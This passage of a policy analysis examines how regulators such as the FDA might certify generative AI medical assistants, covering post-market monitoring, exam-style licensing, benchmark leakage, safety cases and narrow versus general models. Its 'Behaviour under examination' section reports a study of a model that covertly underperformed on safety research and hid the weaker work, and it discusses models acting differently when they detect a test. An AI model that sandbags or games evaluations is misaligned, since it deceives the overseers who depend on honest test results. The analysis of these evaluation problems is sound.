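Not every device would need the last of these. Shadow deployment has the same limitation as EASA's "shadow operations". Shadow deployment suits a tool that drafts X-ray reports but not the medicines assistant, because patients who never see the assistant's first reply can't respond to it.

Open-ended answers also need a benchmark. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). For some products, the right comparison might be the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. These ideas are sensible, but somebody would first have to measure how often the median clinician gives dangerous advice. The FDA has also asked for help choosing sample sizes, and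 a claim about rare errors would still need thousands of cases.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty when it authorises a device if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

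Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024 and sells related services, argues that a study before sale captures one version of a model and one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Both points are correct, but patients bear the cost of the failures it catches. Suppose clinicians review a random share *f* of all conversations and recognise every dangerous answer they see. The expected number of dangerous answers given by the time they find the first is

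$$\frac{1}{f}$$

With a 1% sample, that is 100 dangerous answers regardless of how good the device is, though a better device takes longer to reach that number. Whether the trade is acceptable therefore depends heavily on how much harm a single answer can do. The trade looks much more reasonable for skin creams than for insulin.

FDA guidance already lets evidence gathered after sale settle some remaining doubts about effectiveness, but Lenz writes that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this. The agency also cited the limitations of monitoring after sale when it refused Harrison.ai's petition on radiology software in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. That refusal is compatible with the new idea, because the petition would have removed the review, whereas the new idea would keep it and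 ask for less evidence.

Changes to the device raise the same problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

### A confidential file on the model

Many device makers know little about the models they buy. The FDA suggests that a model's developer could voluntarily send it a "master file" covering matters such as the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with drug capsules, whose manufacturer may be willing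 to disclose the ingredients to the regulator but not to the drug company.

The file would not authorise the model for any use. It would help the FDA's reviewers more than the device maker, who might still have to design safeguards around a component without seeing its file. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

### Disagreement over the FDA's role

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper and describes their advice as widely varied. The disagreement predates the paper. After an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology thought the FDA had to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

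Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an examination modelled on a doctor's licence, for a product that does some of a doctor's work, does not fit clearly under either authority.

### The argument from licensing

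Others proposed the analogy before the FDA did. Innolitics lists three works that the paper cites: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to the FDA's summary, which Eglovitch quotes, two recent studies find generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules and propose an approach modeled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

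The underlying argument has three premises:

1. Authorities license doctors and pilots without a specification of their behaviour.
2. Examinations on a sample of cases, followed by supervised practice, give enough assurance about them.
3. The same kind of evidence would give as much assurance about a model.

No document lists the right action for a doctor or a pilot in every situation, though parts of their work have precise standards (an American private pilot has to hold altitude within 100 feet in a steep turn). But the authorities don't rely on the licence alone. Airliners have two pilots and many warning systems, and pharmacists check prescriptions, because everyone expects licensed people to make mistakes. No pilot has had to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. So even if the whole argument is sound, it supports using a model in a role that a person could hold, with the same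 safeguards, but not in place of a flight-control computer.

It is less clear whether sampled examinations are enough. Step 1 of the US medical licensing examination has at most 280 questions. By the formula for failure-free trials, a perfect score would show only that the candidate gets no more than about 1% of such questions wrong, and candidates can pass with far lower scores. The examination works because examiners already know a lot about people. A student who can adjust one drug for a patient with weak kidneys can usually adjust the next one, and a student who can't will often hesitate or ask. Several years of supervised work then reveal much of what the examination missed.

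Nobody has established similar regularities for language models. Digital Health Insights reports that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the licensing examination in 2023, and a doctor with that score would have gone on to treat patients under supervision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to broad claims of "competency" for this reason and wants the FDA to test particular tasks under defined conditions. The objection is a good one, although the Chamber's members include device makers and model developers, who would probably find narrower tests easier to pass.

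Supporters can fairly reply that a model can sit a much longer examination than a doctor because it doesn't get tired. Even 280,000 questions are feasible if somebody can mark them. But the assurance would then come from the size and realism of the sample, as in any statistical test, and the comparison with doctors would add very little.

### Ten thousand copies of one candidate

A licensing system tolerates gaps in individual knowledge partly because different people have different gaps. Suppose each of 10,000 doctors has a 1% chance of not knowing that two common drugs are dangerous together. About 100 of them won't know. If 10,000 clinics use the same model instead, and the model has the same 1% chance, the expected number is still 100, but the likely outcomes are none and all 10,000. In general, if *N* advisers each have a probability *p* of the gap, and *ρ* is the correlation between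 any two of them, the standard deviation of the number with the gap is

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

This is about 10 for independent doctors (*ρ* = 0) and about 995 for identical copies (*ρ* = 1), where a second opinion from another copy would add nothing.

Doctors are not fully independent of one another either. They learn from the same textbooks, and in the 1990s many American doctors came to believe that opioid painkillers rarely caused addiction. Copies of a model also have an advantage. Examining one examines them all, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it in every copy within a day, which no medical school can do for its graduates. But the correction may change other answers, so the developer would have to repeat the examination before releasing it.

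On balance, the objection does not rule out licensing a model, but it means that a model should face a much harder examination than any one doctor. A model should be compared with a national guideline or a widely used drug, because a single mistake in any of these reaches everyone who relies on it.

### When the questions leak

A model trained on much of the internet may have read the examination. The FDA, according to Innolitics, names this "contamination" as a problem with public benchmarks, along with questions that have become too easy to separate good devices from bad ones. Suppose a share *c* of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its true accuracy on new questions is *a*. Its score is then

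$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If 40% of the questions leaked into a model's training data and it answers all of those correctly, along with 70% of the rest, it scores 82% and would pass an examination with a pass mark of 80%. The examiner could correct the score if they knew the leaked fraction, *c*, but few developers disclose their training data. A search for exact copies would miss translated or reworded questions.

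WSGR reports that the FDA uses the term "benchmarking" for tests that are well defined, published and reusable. Such tests are especially likely to leak into a model's training data, which makes it harder for an examination to replace a specification.

One remedy is for independent organisations to keep the test cases secret, which the FDA has asked about. Secrecy would help a lot, as long as the questions don't go to the model supplier's servers during the test, but it wouldn't stop a company from trying repeatedly. Suppose a device that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company submits ten slightly different versions, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The US medical licensing examination allows four attempts at each step, and a regulator could set a similar limit for devices.

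### Behaviour under examination

People behave better when an examiner is watching, and a model may also behave differently if its input suggests a test. Benchmark cases tend to be tidier than real messages, so a model could learn to tell them apart even if nobody intended this. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported a related effect of a task's stated purpose. On matched coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research, and it did not disclose the weaker work.

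Conventional products have had the same problem. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and to pollute more on the road. European regulators later added tests on public roads. The equivalent for a model is to test it on real messages wherever possible, which is a strong reason to value shadow deployment and reviews of real conversations over benchmarks. These methods make a test much harder to recognise, but they are slow and cover only the situations that come up, so a rare emergency may appear only in a benchmark.

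### The marking scheme

Even a secret, realistic examination needs a marking scheme. Lenz argues that pass marks should come from "design inputs", the medical-device term for the requirements on which a design is based, and objects that the FDA does not discuss how to write them for a generative device. She thinks this question should arguably come before risk and assessment.

An examination therefore replaces only part of a specification. Examiners must still decide which questions matter and state the right answer to each one they ask, but not to every possible question. That is a much smaller task, and medicine has long experience of it. However, inferring from an AI model's answers how it would answer all the other questions lacks the support that the same inference has for human candidates.

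### Safety cases

Regulators in several industries already accept a more flexible form of evidence called a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the European standard for railway signalling systems, EN 50129, also requires one. The developer chooses the evidence but has to state what each piece supports.

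Part of a safety case for the medicines assistant might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply states a dose above the maximum | Conventional code checks every number | Dangerous advice may contain no number |
| The assistant sends emergencies to hospital | Examination with trained actors | The actors play only emergencies that somebody imagined |
| The list of hazards is complete | Expert review and a supervised trial | Patients can ask about anything |
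| The test questions resemble real ones | Records from the trial | Patients change what they ask as they get used to the assistant |
| The model stays as tested | A contract that fixes one version | The supplier may withdraw that version |

The format makes it easy to combine an examination with a monitor, a proof and a contract, and to see what each contributes. It also makes doubts add up. If the assessor has 95% confidence in each of the five claims, and the conclusion needs all of them, confidence in the conclusion could be as low as

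$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75$$

Safety cases have failed badly when their writers assumed from the start that the system was safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. The developers of a popular chatbot could easily make the same mistake after hundreds of millions of conversations without trouble.

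The hardest claim to support in a safety case for a general-purpose model is that every hazard has been identified. Engineers can support it for a runway detector because the detector outputs only coordinates, so the only possible output error is wrong coordinates. Whoever writes the safety case for the medicines assistant cannot argue this way and has to rely on imagination and experience. A good safety case would usefully show the assessor this weakness, but it would contain no evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

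### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The Overarching Properties, which reduce approval to intent, correctness and innocuity, are even more abstract. They don't mention code, traceability or coverage, so a neural network does not inherently fail them.

A developer could try to define the medicines assistant's intended behaviour as "give the advice that a competent pharmacist would give", which the FDA's panel of clinicians would make testable. This definition covers every question without listing any. But pharmacists disagree, so two panels could approve different answers to the same patient, and where a single panel is split, the assistant has no defined behaviour to meet.

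An examination is a natural form of evidence for correctness, but only under foreseeable conditions. For a runway detector, these are weather, light and distance. A developer can foresee only the type of a patient's next sentence, such as a question about side effects, and the type does not determine whether the assistant's answer is dangerous. The developer would also have to include a tolerable error rate in the defined behaviour, because otherwise one bad answer would show that the assistant is incorrect.

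Innocuity looks more permissive than DO-178C because an unneeded part can stay if it does no unacceptable harm. But nobody can divide a language model into needed and unneeded parts, so the developer would have to identify all of the model's abilities and argue that the unneeded ones do no unacceptable harm. The assistant's ability to write resignation letters is harmless, but its willingness to interpret a blood test might not be, and the examiners would discover that willingness only if they tested for it.

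## Do the rules favour narrow systems, and should they?

None of the main software standards for aircraft, medical devices and railways sets separate requirements for narrow and general-purpose models. If the rules favour narrow systems, it is because a narrow system needs less further evidence for approval than a general-purpose one that does the same task and scores the same in tests.

Suppose an online hospital wants software to sort patients' messages into four queues: repeat prescriptions, appointments, questions for a doctor, and emergencies. One supplier offers a small classifier that can output only one of the four labels. Another offers a language model with written instructions to sort each message and send the patient a short reply. In a test on 3,000 messages, both choose the right queue 97% of the time.

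Testing on those 3,000 messages gives the hospital most of the evidence it needs about the classifier, whose only possible mistake is to choose the wrong queue. The language model also writes replies, which might tell a patient to double a dose, so its supplier needs evidence about those too. If patients discover that it answers other questions, the supplier has to test many more messages. By the formula for failure-free trials, it takes about 300 messages of each kind to show that fewer than 1% of the outputs for that kind are dangerous. That is 1,200 messages for the four queues, but 150,000 for an assistant that answers 500 kinds of question.

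The classifier's supplier trained the model on the hospital's old messages, so it can keep the test messages out of the training data. It also decides when the model changes. The other supplier may have to rely on what its vendor says about the training data and any changes to the model.

Comparison with existing products also favours narrow systems. Innolitics notes that American devices built on foundation models must still show equivalence to predicates, the existing devices used for comparison, which are often narrower. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities conflict with the EU's approach to risk management even after a company has specialised the model for medicine.

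Narrow systems have no advantage at either end of the avionics scale, because even a small network cannot meet the objectives of level A, and level E has no objectives. Narrowness helps most in between, for functions such as triage and pilot alerts, where an authority might accept measured performance as evidence.

It also helps much less if the second supplier discards everything the language model writes except one of the four labels, which is roughly how Aidoc uses its broad model. The model could still treat text in a patient's message as an instruction, and the supplier would still depend on the model's vendor. But the hospital would no longer have to worry about what the replies contain.

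### Restriction by prompt

The cheapest way to restrict a language model is to tell it what its job is. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including a medical scheduler, which listed what each should do and refuse and gave examples. They then asked the assistants unrelated exam questions, first plainly and then after another model had rewritten each question to look relevant to the assistant's job. These are some of the results in English:

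| Model | Accepted questions within its job | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral was best at refusing disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Prompts that directed the models back to their instructions helped considerably, improving Llama-3.3's refusals by 41%.

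An honest message can combine an appointment request with a medical question, such as when a patient asks to move an appointment and whether to stop taking a blood thinner beforehand. It has the same form as an exam question disguised as an appointment request, which few patients will send. Newer models may follow their instructions better, but an assessor would need figures for the particular model.

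An earlier paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), tested whether instructions could keep two popular models within the FDA's limits for software that does not count as a device, a restriction with direct legal consequences. Both readily gave device-like advice anyway.

### Restriction by training

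Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, usually adds a skill without removing the others. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 adapted for medicine, scored only slightly lower than the original on general tests. Its developers present this as an advantage, since medical work often calls for general abilities. But it also means an assessor can infer little from the medical label about what else the model can do.

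Deleting parts of a model does not neatly isolate a skill either. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), researchers tried to cut a language model down to one that only predicts Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a similar attempt on DeepSeek-R1, a large model with many separate blocks of weights. A version that kept the blocks most useful for coding still scored about 42% on US medical licensing exam questions.

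Other researchers have tried to train an unwanted ability out of a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this removes the ability or only hides it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the second model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both English and Korean text. When they then trained both models on a little Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which showed that the earlier training had hidden its Korean without removing it.

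A third network, which started from random weights and was trained only to copy the twin's outputs (a method called distillation), was about as slow to learn Korean as the twin. Distillation also worked when the network copied a model whose Korean the researchers had suppressed by standard methods, so they didn't need a twin that had never been trained on Korean.

A hidden ability may still cause harm even though patients cannot retrain the hospital's model. Lee and colleagues point out that unusual prompts can also bring out suppressed abilities, and a later update might restore one by accident. Distillation therefore gives an assessor better grounds for confidence than fine-tuning does, although these experiments mostly used very small models.

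This method removes only abilities that somebody has named and collected examples of. That is easy for Korean, but nobody has a complete list of a chatbot's unwanted abilities. A developer can avoid needing such a list by training a new network on only the wanted task. For example, the hospital could have a large language model label 50,000 old messages, have its staff check the labels, and train the four-label classifier on the result. The classifier would be a narrow learned model, and the language model only a development tool. But the classifier might lack the broad knowledge that helps a large model understand an unusual message.

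### Which kind of model does the job better?

Favouring narrow systems does little harm if they perform as well as general ones. Two studies from June 2026 compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a language model specialised in answering doctors' questions, and came to opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute over a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, which found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of three AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and three physicians rated each response to 100 real questions from doctors. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and objecting that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. Oermann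 stands by the study and says the researchers made the required disclosures.

In the second study, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions without knowing which system wrote them. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost:

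| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence ran this survey and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own users. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. But nobody who wrote the study has a tie to the company, and physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers. When Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the same answers, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, which is a reason to give less weight to the part of Oermann's study that relied on AI judges.

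Neither study settles much about certification. OpenEvidence accepts any clinical question and replies in free text, so it has most of the specification problems of a general-purpose model. The studies also ranked answers, whereas a regulator would need to know how many were dangerous.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports a closer test of narrowness, using a task much like the imaginary hospital's sorting of patients' requests. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on data from the hospital in the study, beat a general model with 7 billion and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical language model. But the two larger models had no training on that hospital's categories, so the result mostly shows the value of that training.

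Specialised models have a mixed record on broader medical tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning improved models on most of its datasets. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on treatment plans, where the best general models reached about 96%.

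General models may also cope better with unusual cases. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models adapted poorly to rare types of medical image and that general models were a viable alternative. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as drug doses, and a general model for tricky cases.

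An overall score can hide this advantage. Suppose 1% of the hospital's messages are unusual, so the 3,000 test messages include 30 of them. If the classifier sorts 12 of these correctly and the language model sorts 24, the 12 extra messages add only 0.4 percentage points to the language model's overall score. An authority that compared the overall scores and then chose the system that needed less further evidence would pick the one that is worse in rare emergencies. The best remedy is to test many more unusual messages, so that the language model's supplier can demonstrate the advantage instead of asserting it.

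### The cost of waiting for evidence

The main argument for favouring narrow systems is that approval should depend on evidence. Testers look for the faults they can imagine, and a system with more abilities can have more faults that nobody imagined. On this view, it is fair to require more evidence from the developer of a general-purpose model, because the extra evidence covers the extra things the model might do.

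Critics can reply that delay also kills people. Suppose a new medical assistant has a probability *q* of being sound, in which case it saves *b* lives a year. Otherwise it has a hidden fault that costs *h* lives a year until somebody notices, after *T* years. Further testing would take *D* years and would find the fault. Releasing the assistant now saves more lives on average if

$$q\,b\,D > (1-q)\,h\,T$$

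An assistant might have an 80% chance of being sound, saving 100 lives a year if it is and causing 300 deaths a year if it is not. If testing takes a year, immediate release is better only if the fault would be discovered within 16 months. A wrong label in a queue might be noticed within days, once a doctor opened the message. Subtly bad advice in a private conversation could go unnoticed for years, so the case for early release is weakest for the most open-ended products.

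The formula assumes that further testing would find the fault. If no tester would think to look for it, more testing only delays the benefits, which weakens the argument for demanding more tests of general-purpose models. A small supervised release then makes more sense, because it exposes few people while clinicians watch for problems nobody predicted.

On balance, the rules' preference for narrow systems is justified where a model's wide range of outputs reaches the user, as it does in free text. It is much harder to justify where the product can output only a few labels. An authority has good reason to ask the supplier of such a product about updates and training data, but little reason to demand more performance evidence just because the underlying model can also do unrelated tasks.

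### Use outside the rules

Strict rules can also push companies and patients towards products that no authority has reviewed. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", doing things such as administrative work or following up on established guidelines.

Meanwhile, people take their symptoms to ordinary chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June. They found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons:

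| Reason | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- |
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To find out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To understand laboratory results | 20% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

Nearly all of these users found the information at least somewhat helpful. But in a Gallup survey reported in Eurasia Review's *Millions Of Americans Now Consult AI*, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure is not a reliable measure of the real error rate, because patients can mistake good advice for bad and may not recognise the most dangerous answers.

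Most people use chatbots in addition to doctors. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a health-policy organisation, in which about eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about three in ten from AI. But KFF's own report on the poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), says that trouble affording or getting care was part of the reason people turned to AI, particularly younger adults.

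Relaxing standards to help approved products compete would give chatbot companies little reason to apply for approval, since they already reach the same users without it. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly does so.

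Others therefore want wider oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

Wider oversight could mean a duty to test how chatbots respond to medical emergencies and to report serious harm. This would address the worst risks directly and would be lighter than full device review, which a chatbot that answers questions on every subject could hardly pass. A ban on health answers would be hard to enforce, because models are poor at keeping to a subject, and it would hurt people who cannot see a doctor.

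Unregulated use should still affect how safe regulators require approved products to be. Suppose a free chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 health conversations, and a company can show that its own assistant does so in fewer than one in 1,000. If the regulator requires one in 10,000, the company may abandon the product, and its potential patients will keep using the chatbot. Approving the assistant would help only if those patients switched to it, which a trial could measure.
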